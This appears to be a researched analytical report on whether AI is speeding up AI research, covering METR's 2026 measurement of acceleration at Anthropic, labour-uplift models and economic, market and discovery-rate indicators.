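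However, output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and then 8 times. Kwa thinks longer code explains little of the later growth, because AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period. The model also leaves out any help AI might give with the rest of the job. A 1.3-fold speed-up there would raise the basic estimate from 2.8 to 3.2.

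Kwa settles on about 2.5. Redwood Research's guess of 1.55 fits the same formula only if the eightfold increase in lines of code is worth a 2.4-fold increase at the old quality. Anthropic could help settle the disagreement by having engineers grade a random sample of old and new code for usefulness, and by publishing how much time its researchers spent coding before and after they had AI.

### One link of the loop

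Labour uplift, however exactly measured, covers only the link from AI to research labour. METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic deals with the next link, from research labour to overall progress. Whether the loop sustains itself depends more on how uplift changes from one model to the next than on its level.

Suppose one company's uplift stays at 4 for three generations of models while another's rises from 1.2 to 1.5 to 2. The first company gets more help from AI, but a constant amount of help can't keep progress accelerating. The second company could be closer to self-sustaining acceleration despite its smaller uplift.

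A series of comparable measurements would therefore be more useful than a single high number. METR's survey provides a rough series, in which the median respondent estimated the gain in value at 1.3-fold for March 2025, twofold for March 2026 and 2.5-fold for March 2027. The first figure relies on memory and the last is a forecast. An analyst who trusted all three would still need an estimate of *r*.

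## METR's 2026 study of acceleration at Anthropic

In 2026, METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic measuring how much faster the company's models were improving, which labour uplift alone doesn't show. It had access to data that Anthropic does not publish. In November, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Outsiders can partly check the first conclusion but have little evidence to check the second.

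### Access and redactions

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's own list, which also includes measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up the company's work, and forecasts for a future model.

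The data covered models that Anthropic had never released. METR did not ask to try them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR placed each one on the timeline at the date when most employees could use it. An outsider who watches only public releases would miss such models, even though staff may already be using them to build their successors.

METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline requests for data and redact anything non-public. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers accelerate. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's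 work harder to check.

METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. Bot Mutiny also reports METR's warning that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

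### How fast the index rose

The main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It includes Anthropic's internal benchmarks as well as public ones, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. METR found that AECI scores rose by about 15 points a year from March 2024 to October 2025 and by about 29 points a year after that, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

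In the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) quote METR's finding in another form: Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the year to October 2026 as in the previous two years.

The interval excludes a constant pace, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR changed the assumed distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

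The choice of break date mattered even more when few models had come out after the break. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes Anthropic's own calculations from April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview was the newest model. The slope rose 1.86-fold with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, and 4.28-fold with the break one model later, at Opus 4.6. METR had more models to work with by October, but the earlier figures show how much one high score can change the estimated slope of a short series.

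The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's scores may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the later increase look too large. Other companies may also tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would distort the comparison. The estimate may also fall because the earlier period includes OpenAI's fast progress after the 2024 break, so adding OpenAI's models raises the earlier pace to which the past year is compared.

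METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. This judgement relied partly on redacted evidence, and the team was not unanimous. Anthropic said in the public version of its August risk report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of research. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thinks it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

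There is fairly good evidence that Anthropic sped up on tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, but the evidence is weaker for work without clear answers. Many benchmarks in the AECI are also close to saturation, so the newest scores are the least certain.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7, so AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure. The same share would give 1.2 if the pace had risen only 1.3-fold, and 2.4 if it had tripled.

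METR confidently ruled out one important alternative explanation, that the computing power used for training had begun to grow faster. It thought causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Most of its reasons for the 80% figure are redacted.

In interviews, one researcher said that staff used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another named hiring as probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. A third favoured a non-AI cause, which Anthropic redacted. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

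Hiring can explain an acceleration only if it also sped up or brought in better people. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) guesses that the number of capabilities researchers grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 a year, which is no faster than total staff grew at leading companies between 2023 and 2025. If the guess is right, faster hiring is a poor explanation for the acceleration, though better hires might help explain it.

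The timing is a problem for any explanation based on AI alone. In February 2026 Amodei put the total speed-up from coding models at 15% to 20%. If Anthropic was already progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, other causes must have contributed a factor of about 1.6 then. METR guesses that by October they contributed a factor of only about 1.15. Either the other causes shrank almost exactly as AI's contribution grew, or the pace changed during the year.

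Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview also suggests that the early acceleration had causes other than AI assistance. After interviewing the people involved, the company said it was confident that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from the AI models of the time. Those gains fall within the period METR counts as accelerated.

### Reasoning training that arrived late

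The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist gives a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024. The 2024 break, which Epoch AI links to reasoning models, was mostly an acceleration by OpenAI, whose models improved so quickly that they became the industry's frontier. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025. It looked much like OpenAI's, with the slope roughly doubling and the trend roughly straight before and after, and it is also visible in the public index.

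If AI had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, nostalgebraist argues, the frontier should now be moving about four times as fast as it did originally. Instead, each company sped up once, by about the same factor. No one attributed OpenAI's speedup to AI agents, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic's speedup may therefore also come from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which it adopted later than OpenAI did.

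This argument fits METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025. METR's finding on computing power doesn't refute the argument, because a company can move computing power from pre-training to reinforcement learning without increasing the total any faster. But the argument holds only if Anthropic was slow to expand the method, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already reason at length in February 2025. It is also more about how the acceleration began than why it continued. A new method could have started the acceleration and AI could be sustaining it a year later, which is close to what METR concluded.

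As with the 2024 break, later scores should help to decide between the explanations, because growing help from AI would keep raising Anthropic's pace.

A similar dispute began over OpenAI later in November, when METR published an analysis of a recent acceleration in pre-training there. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that the acceleration coincides with a model code-named Spud, finished around March 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud as the result of two years of research. By gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years. Once it solved that problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research and a backlog of computing power almost at once. gw considers this explanation the null hypothesis, without claiming that it is certain.

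### A jump from a larger model family

Mythos Preview was reportedly the first of a new family of models larger than Opus, and a larger model might raise the index once without changing the pace afterwards. Judging from a chart, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts Opus 4.6 at about 153 on the AECI and Mythos Preview, released two months later, at about 161. The old trend would have produced a rise of less than three points in that time, rather than about eight.

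If scores jumped once by about five points and then rose at the old pace, the year to October 2026 would look about 1.35 times as fast as earlier years. Researchers can distinguish this from a lasting change by looking at the scores of later models. Six months after the jump, a model would score about 8 points above Mythos Preview if progress had returned to the old pace, and about 14 points above it if the new pace had continued.

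Some of this later evidence came from models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz argues that a single jump with no change of pace is compatible with the public models alone, but not with the internal ones. Including the internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR likewise found that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible than a single jump.

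There could be both a jump and a steeper slope. Using METR's chart, dprkay fitted a jump at Mythos Preview together with a change of slope, and the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. Delaying the change by ten weeks, to give researchers time to use the new model, raised the ratio to 1.69. These fits matched the data well. They are informal, use few models and have wide margins of error, but they show that METR's 1.9 may include part of a one-time gain.

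Two of the unreleased models also share dates with public models and differ from them by less than two points, so dprkay takes them to be versions of the same models, which means they aren't independent evidence. The Opus models have recently improved by about 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. This difference can't last, because the smaller Opus models would soon overtake the larger Mythos models. Anthropic may be training Opus models on the outputs of Mythos models, which would let them catch up temporarily.

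### Cotra's calculation of labour uplift

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that AI must be giving researchers a labour uplift of about ten if it has doubled the pace of progress. Cotra calls this estimate very uncertain. She works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence.

AI capability grows through more computing power for training and better software. If each contributes half of progress and computing power keeps growing at its old pace, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If software contributes two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

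That range is reasonable. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and software efficiency triples, software progress must become 3.4 times as fast to double the pace of overall progress. If software efficiency instead grows tenfold a year, software progress must become 2.7 times as fast. Both figures are lower if AI caused only 80% of the acceleration.

**Software to labour.** Cotra next assumes that labour and computing power for experiments have equal weight in research, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. Research output is then the square root of labour times the square root of computing power. If computing power stays on its old path, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up, so two to three becomes four to nine. The result is sensitive to both assumptions:

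| Weight of labour | Elasticity of substitution | Uplift to double software progress | Uplift to triple software progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 2 | 3.3 | 6.1 |
| Two thirds | 1 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| One half | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| One third | 1 | 8 | 27 |
| One half | 0.83 | 4.5 | 12 |
| One half | 0.67 | 5.8 | 42 |
| One half | 0.5 | impossible | impossible |

The calculation also assumes that computing power for experiments has not grown unusually fast. METR ruled out faster growth in training computing power, which is a different quantity. If Anthropic now had twice as much computing power for experiments as expected from its old trend, a 2.5-fold increase in software progress would need a labour uplift of about 3 instead of 6.

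Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the same uplift speeds up progress less over time. Cotra therefore raises her estimate from between four and nine to about ten. The size of this correction depends on *r*. Suppose software efficiency used to triple every year and now improves twice as fast. After six months, it is 1.7 times as high as it would have been. If *r* is 1, research effort has to be 1.7 times as high to keep up the new pace. If computing power grows only as it would have anyway, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or threefold, on top of the initial fourfold uplift.

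| Time at twice the old pace of software progress | Uplift needed if *r* = 1 | Uplift needed if *r* = 1.5 | Uplift needed if *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 months | 6.9 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| 6 months | 12 | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| 12 months | 36 | 17 | 12 |

If software progress only had to double, an uplift of ten would be enough for about five months when *r* is 1, or ten months when *r* is 2. But doubling overall progress takes more than doubling software progress. If software has to improve 2.5 times as fast, the uplift needed after six months is about 32 when *r* is 1 and 14 when *r* is 2. Ten is therefore fairly low unless AI became the main cause only recently or *r* is well above 1.

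Cotra notes that her estimate agrees surprisingly well with what Anthropic's staff say. In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, they reported being about 12 times as fast on average with the best internal model. METR treats these polls as very loose evidence. If the reported speedup overstates the gain in value as much as it did in METR's earlier survey of technical workers, the staff's true uplift is less than tenfold.

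Other estimates of how uplift affects overall progress differ widely. In April, Anthropic thought that doubling the speed of progress would take an uplift of roughly 40, about ten times the fourfold uplift its staff had reported. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that a fourfold uplift would make progress about 1.75 times as fast, which is close to Redwood's guess that an uplift of about five would double its speed. If the speed of progress rises as a fixed power of uplift, a true uplift of 12 would make progress 1.6 times as fast on Anthropic's figures, 2.1 times on Cotra's and 2.7 times on Greenblatt's.

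Kwa estimated that labour uplift at Anthropic was 2.5 in mid-2026. Under Cotra's square-root formula, that would speed up software progress by a factor of 1.6 and overall progress by about 1.3, before any allowance for harder ideas. The overall figure is at the bottom of METR's range. If Kwa is right, either AI's help grew very quickly after June, AI caused much less of the speed-up than METR thinks, or overall progress has not doubled.

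### Whether the feedback sustains itself

METR did not establish that the loop sustains itself. It understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". METR also saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop further acceleration over the next year. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) notes that METR was not confident about this and that Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

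Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, breaks the feedback into three links. He now thinks a rise in capability adds much more research labour than he once believed. He is also slightly more confident that extra labour raises total research effort even when computing power is limited, and that extra effort raises capability. If AI did double the pace of progress without faster growth in training computing power, the most extreme view of compute bottlenecks is wrong. But a milder bottleneck could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Davidson concludes that the loop may or may not sustain itself.

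His first link relies on attributing the acceleration to AI. He argues that those who doubt this should conclude that research effort produces more progress than they thought, unless hiring or computing power for experiments also sped up. That does not follow if the cause was a training method that companies can adopt only once, because such a method makes progress easier for a while without raising the returns to later research.

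Lifland and colleagues, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, changed their forecasts more. All of them now expect AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027, if no one deliberately slows development. Before METR's study, the one who expected the fastest progress gave even odds of this happening before 2029. The forecasters assume that METR's estimates are broadly correct, so their new forecasts are not additional evidence about the feedback loop.

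The calculation about harder ideas gives a rough test. To hold software progress at twice its old pace, labour uplift has to grow about ninefold a year if *r* is 1, or threefold if *r* is 2. It has to grow faster than that for progress to keep speeding up while chips and staff grow as before. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in March and a 12-fold gain in October, a threefold rise in seven months. Holding the doubled pace over that period would have required a 3.6-fold rise if *r* is 1, or 1.9-fold if *r* is 2, so the reported rise is enough only if *r* is above about 1.2.

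That is close to the middle of the published estimates of *r*, so the test is inconclusive. The two polls also covered different models and used different questions. Comparing them is still more useful than looking at either number alone, because if respondents exaggerated by a constant factor, the ratio between the two results would be unchanged.

The AECI could eventually provide a better test, but the accelerated period is only a year long, and METR fits a single straight line to it. dprkay suspects that Anthropic moved at about 1.5 times its old pace for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old pace. That would be super-exponential growth, but with so few models and such uncertain scores, a single steeper line fits just as well.

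## Signs in the economy, in markets and in the rate of discovery

Anthropic controls most of the evidence behind METR's findings, but anyone can look up national accounts, bond prices and lists of solved problems. If AI research began to accelerate on its own, the effects should eventually show up in this public data. However, most of these measures also rise in an ordinary investment boom.

### Nordhaus's model and tests

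In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) proposed six tests for an approaching "singularity", which he defined as economic growth above 20% a year. The paper first appeared in 2015, and a journal published the final version in 2021.

The underlying model has two inputs, labour and "information capital", such as computers and software. Output grows as follows:

growth of output = capital's share × (improvement in computing + growth of capital) + labour's share × growth of labour

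Suppose computing improves by 10% a year, the stock of capital grows by 3% and the workforce is constant. Output grows by 5.2% if capital's share is 40%, and by 10.4% if it is 80%. Whether growth accelerates therefore depends on whether capital's share rises, which depends on the elasticity of substitution between information capital and labour. If the elasticity is below 1, capital's share and growth in output per person both fall towards zero, because more computing cannot make up for scarce labour. If it is 1, growth is steady. If it is above 1, capital's share rises towards 100%, and growth keeps accelerating because people invest part of the extra output in more information capital.

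In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and computing that improves by 10% a year, growth explodes after about 70 years. Wages also soar, even though workers' share of income shrinks towards zero.

In this model, computing improves by the same percentage every year, and the acceleration comes from reinvestment rather than from faster AI research. The tests are therefore designed to detect a feedback loop through the whole economy, and they could all be negative even if software were improving itself inside one company.

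| Test | What the model predicts | US data up to about 2015 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Above 1 | About 1, too uncertain to say which side | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Peaked in the 1950s, 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income | Rising towards 100% | Up by almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive |
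| Capital relative to output | Rising ever faster | Falling slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising towards 100% | Rising, but not for computers themselves | Positive |
| Unmeasured gains from computing, visible as faster productivity growth in other industries | Rising | No broad increase | Negative |

Nordhaus extended the two positive trends into the future. In his simulation, growth passed 20% a year when capital's share of income passed 80%. At the recent pace, capital's share in the US would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach 80% of all capital. He concluded that "the Singularity is not near".

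He also checked whether consumers were spending more of their money on the goods whose prices fell fastest, which would raise average growth. Across 89 kinds of spending since 1929, they were spending a slightly smaller share on those goods.

These results are out of date, since the data end before the transformer existed. The extrapolation was also weak, because a straight-line projection can't predict an acceleration.

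### Productivity

Output per hour in US businesses outside farming has grown by 2.1% a year since late 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That is faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but the same as the average since 1947. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports an annual rate of 3.6% for the third quarter of 2026, but single quarters are noisy. Growth over the full year to that quarter was again 2.1%.

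Economists disagree about whether AI is already contributing to productivity growth. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, estimated that productivity grew 2.7% in 2025, almost double the average of the past decade, and thought the gains from AI were starting to appear (Fortune, 2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics has since put 2025 productivity growth for all businesses at 2.2%, down from 3.0% in 2024.

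*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a different explanation for the pickup in productivity growth since 2022. Many companies kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021, then let their workforces shrink. Output kept growing at its earlier pace while hours worked hardly grew, so output per hour rose without any new technology. In the internet boom of 1995–2000, by contrast, output growth accelerated.

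Industry data support this account. Industries that had kept the most surplus workers later cut hours the most, while none of six measures of AI exposure predicted which industries would do so. However, the detailed productivity figures end in 2024, before AI agents became widely useful. A more recent estimate also supports the account. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco found that productivity grew by 0.07% in the year to early 2026, after correcting for how hard companies were using their workers and machines.

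Productivity growth near its long-run average needs neither an AI boom nor feedback in AI research to explain it.

### Labour's share of income

Capital's share has moved more clearly in the direction Nordhaus's model predicts. In the third quarter of 2026, workers received 53.0% of output outside farming, the lowest share since the Bureau of Labor Statistics began the series in 1947. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that, on a broader measure, 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half of national income.

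Labour's share began to decline long before current AI. Popular Information gives a share of 63.9% for early 2000, which implies an average fall of about 0.4 percentage points a year since then. At that pace, capital's share would reach Nordhaus's 80% around 2105, close to his original date. But FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector*, a data series published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows a faster recent fall in labour's share of 1.6%, or almost 0.9 percentage points, in a year. If that continued, capital's share would reach 80% around 2065.

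Several things other than AI could reduce labour's share. Gulf Daily News lists weaker unions and globalisation among the causes of the long decline. An investment boom can also reduce it by raising the profits of companies that sell chips and computing power. Feedback in AI research would reduce the national share only once AI replaced many workers elsewhere, because AI companies employ so few people.

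### Investment in computing

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, by Wachter and Wachter (2026), adds up capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Much of the early spending went to things other than AI, such as warehouses.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, billions of dollars | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
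| As a percentage of US GDP | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| As a percentage of US private fixed investment | 3.3 | 4.3 | 7.1 | 13.7 | 19.2 |

The telecommunications boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5% of GDP. The comparison is approximate because the companies' spending is worldwide, while the GDP figure covers only the US.

If these companies expect to at least break even, they must expect AI to become much more productive. Wachter and Wachter calculate that the planned spending makes sense if productivity in the AI sector has risen about 2.7-fold. AI would then add between 5 and 58 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030, depending on whether more such jumps follow.

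This method measures what executives expect, and they may be wrong. *Russell's Teapot* (Storm, 2026) argues that AI investment is a bubble near its peak, citing cash shortages at AI companies and a developing price war. Even if the executives are right, they could be expecting high demand for ordinary AI services. The spending also makes feedback harder to detect, because the extra chips could speed up progress even without feedback.

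### Stanford's updated tests

Brynjolfsson's group, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, maintains a successor to Nordhaus's tests called *Tracking the economic singularity*. In July 2026, the lab graded 12 indicators and found no decisive evidence of a transformation. Two indicators gave "strong" evidence, four gave "mild" evidence and six were neutral, including growth in output, labour productivity and energy use.

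The lab dropped three of Nordhaus's tests. It considers the elasticity of substitution and unmeasured productivity too hard to track. It also thinks the ratio of capital to output could rise or fall, because automation might let each unit of capital produce ever more.

For each indicator, the lab fits a trend to data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and simulates how the indicator would vary if the trend had gone flat in 2010. Evidence is "strong" if the actual value is in the top 5% of the simulations and "mild" if it is in the next 15%. An indicator that only continued its old upward trend can therefore count as strong evidence. The lab says this is what happened with the two indicators it graded strong, which are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets.

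With 12 indicators, chance alone would produce an average of 0.6 strong grades and 1.8 mild ones. The actual counts are higher, but several indicators overlap.

### Why economy-wide figures move late

Even a powerful loop would be hard to see in national accounts at first. If AI companies produced 0.5% of GDP and doubled their output in a year, they would add half a percentage point to growth. Annualised quarterly productivity growth in US businesses ranged from −1.0% to 5.2% during 2025, so an extra half point could easily go unnoticed.

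In Nordhaus's model, computing can dominate the economy only if information capital makes up a growing share of inputs, so a large effect has to appear in economic statistics. That is a good reason to doubt claims that AI is already transforming the whole economy, but a weaker reason to doubt a feedback loop that runs only through software. In the earlier example with *r* = 1.2, software efficiency rises almost 600-fold in three years on a fixed stock of chips, without any new capital for statisticians to count.

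The accounts can also give a false alarm, because companies may build data centres in anticipation of a transformation that never comes.

### Long-term interest rates

Interest rates could give an earlier signal because they depend on what investors expect. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that anyone who expects transformative AI has less reason to save. People who expect to be much richer later will want to spend some of that wealth now, and savings will be worthless if AI kills everyone. In either case, borrowers would have to offer higher real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates to attract savings.

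The standard formula for a safe real rate, leaving out uncertainty about growth, is roughly

real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth + annual risk of extinction

where γ measures how quickly extra spending loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 10% a year raises the rate by 8 percentage points. An annual extinction risk of 2% adds another 2 points.

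When Chow and colleagues first made the argument, real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

Critics have questioned this inference in both directions. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues that "economic growth" covers different things, and that how much people want to spend in advance could depend on what AI will let them buy. For example, someone who expects new medicines in 2040 can't borrow to get them sooner.

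Uncertainty can also keep safe interest rates low when people expect a boom. In Wachter and Wachter's model, long-run growth averages about 7% a year, but the safe rate rises by only about half a percentage point because the outcome is so uncertain that people still want safe assets. Most of the effect appears as a higher expected return on shares.

High interest rates are also an ambiguous sign. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that expect their wealth at the time of an AI breakthrough to determine how much AI labour they will control. In the model, competition for that wealth raises interest rates substantially before any breakthrough. Heavy borrowing to build data centres could also raise rates.

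Stanford's tracker treats the current real interest rate on ten-year US government bonds as mild evidence of transformation, because the rate is elevated but within its historical range. At most, the rate suggests that investors expect more growth, and investors know little about the speed of research inside AI companies. Share prices have the same limitation, even when a bubble test detects explosive growth in them.

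### Revenue and the price of computing power

Revenue is harder to manipulate than a benchmark score, because customers have to pay. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year.

Todd points out that much of this apparently super-exponential growth comes from Anthropic's growing share of the total. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 90 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with 10 and grows tenfold.

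| Year | Slower company | Faster company | Total | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 | |
| 1 | 315 | 100 | 415 | 4.2-fold |
| 2 | 1,103 | 1,000 | 2,103 | 5.1-fold |
| 3 | 3,859 | 10,000 | 13,859 | 6.6-fold |

Total growth rises every year even though neither company accelerates. Testing each company separately avoids this false alarm. Anthropic did accelerate in early 2026, when its revenue tripled in three months, but Todd doubted that it could keep this up with the available computing power.

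Faster revenue growth at one company wouldn't show that AI was speeding up research. Customers may be adopting existing models more quickly, or the company may be taking sales from its competitors.

Todd also suggests watching the price of renting chips. If AI workers became as useful as people, companies would bid up the price of the chips that run them. Todd estimates that an H100, a widely used AI chip that rented for about $2 an hour, could run about ten workers at the level of GPT-5. An American office worker costs about $50 an hour. The price of computing power had fallen by about 30% a year, then rose by 30% in four months. But the popularity of coding agents could explain that rise, as Todd acknowledges, and so could a shortage of chips.

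### Rates of discovery

In METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush searched public records of discoveries for signs of faster progress. They compared recent rates of discovery with earlier ones, treating January 2026 as a possible break. They used charts rather than formal tests, and AI agents collected and analysed the data, so METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

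**Security flaws** show the sharpest acceleration. The table covers a data-transfer tool (cURL), an encryption library (OpenSSL), a browser (Firefox) and Microsoft's products. The fourth column extrapolates the 2026 count to a full year.

| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026 | Annual pace compared with 2025 | 2026 flaws linked to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 15 |
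| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 18 to 27 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 26 |

Two broad databases also grew. By early August, the US national database had recorded as many flaws as in all of 2025, and a database of flaws in open-source software had recorded significantly more.

Changes in searching and reporting could produce part of this rise. Anthropic pledged up to $100 million in model credits for finding and fixing flaws, so people may be searching harder. Microsoft dates each flaw by when it publishes the fix, so clearing a backlog would look like a burst of discovery. People may also report minor problems they once ignored. In cURL, 12 of the 15 flaws linked to AI were low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21.

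But the number of serious flaws has also risen. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 flaws of high or critical severity published by notable organisations in June, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. The security firm VulnCheck found that the number of flaws attackers are known to have used grew by only 10% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while the number of all recorded flaws grew by 45%. Attackers may take months or years to exploit a flaw, so this gap could narrow.

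The acceleration is probably real, and AI probably caused much of it. But fixing cURL doesn't produce a better AI model, so the acceleration is evidence of AI's abilities and not of feedback. It may also be temporary, if AI is quickly finding flaws that had built up over decades.

**Mathematics** probably accelerated as well, but the measures are poor. Monthly combinatorics papers on the preprint server arXiv rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. AI makes papers easier to write, so the number of papers could nearly double without the number of discoveries doing the same.

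Lists of open problems are less affected by the number of papers. The largest list METR used comes from a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The rate of solutions rose in 2024 and again in 2026, when AI solved many of the problems. METR dated each solution by the year of the paper cited for it, but the site's maintainer warns against using the site to measure how quickly mathematicians solve problems. METR has no good explanation for the 2024 rise, which may have had nothing to do with AI.

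The other lists are short:

- In Ben Green's list of 100 problems, mathematicians solved 13 from 2019 to 2025. By mid-August 2026 they had solved two more and half of another, with AI involved in one of the two and in the half. Even if the half counts as a full solution, chance alone would produce three or more in that time about one time in nine at the old rate.
- Of Steve Smale's 18 problems, five had solutions by August, including an AI-assisted counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.
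- The Open Problems Project lists 78 problems in computational geometry. Researchers had solved 17, most of them by 2010 and none with AI.
- David Hilbert's list from 1900 and the seven Millennium Prize Problems had no recent solutions in METR's data. METR considers both lists too sparse to show a change of pace.

Algorithmic progress is the closest public measure of the work that drives the feedback loop. METR found no clear acceleration in any of the seven series it examined.

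| Series | Recent progress | AI's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Training a small language model quickly (NanoGPT) | Regular gains since September 2025, after months of little progress | Five improvements, a small share of the total |
| Training an image classifier quickly (CIFAR-10) | Latest accepted record cut the time by about 23% | Set that record |
| Compressing Wikipedia text (Hutter Prize) | No new record since October 2023 | None reported |
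| Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program | Gains of 13%, 9%, 13% and 1% in 2022–2025 | None reported |
| Solutions to a library of optimisation problems (MIPLIB) | Biggest waves in 2019–2020 | None reported |
| Stockfish chess program | About 50 rating points a year since 2013 | One small speed improvement |
| Theoretical speed limit for multiplying large matrices | Tiny gains since 2010 | None |

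METR found this puzzling, because researchers had already used AI to improve on the best results for several optimisation problems. One possible explanation is that people have spent much less on using AI for these problems than on using it to find security flaws. The problems may also be harder for AI, or AI companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret.

Secrecy could hide real acceleration in AI training. Anthropic also limits how much its public Claude Fable 5 model helps develop frontier language models, so outsiders may not be able to match the company's internal progress. But Stockfish is open-source, so secrecy is unlikely to be hiding acceleration there. At least until August, AI's ability to speed up software research seems to have varied a lot between problems.

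A large gain in one component can also have little effect on the whole system. METR cites AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that sped up one operation in Gemini's training by 23%, which reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%.

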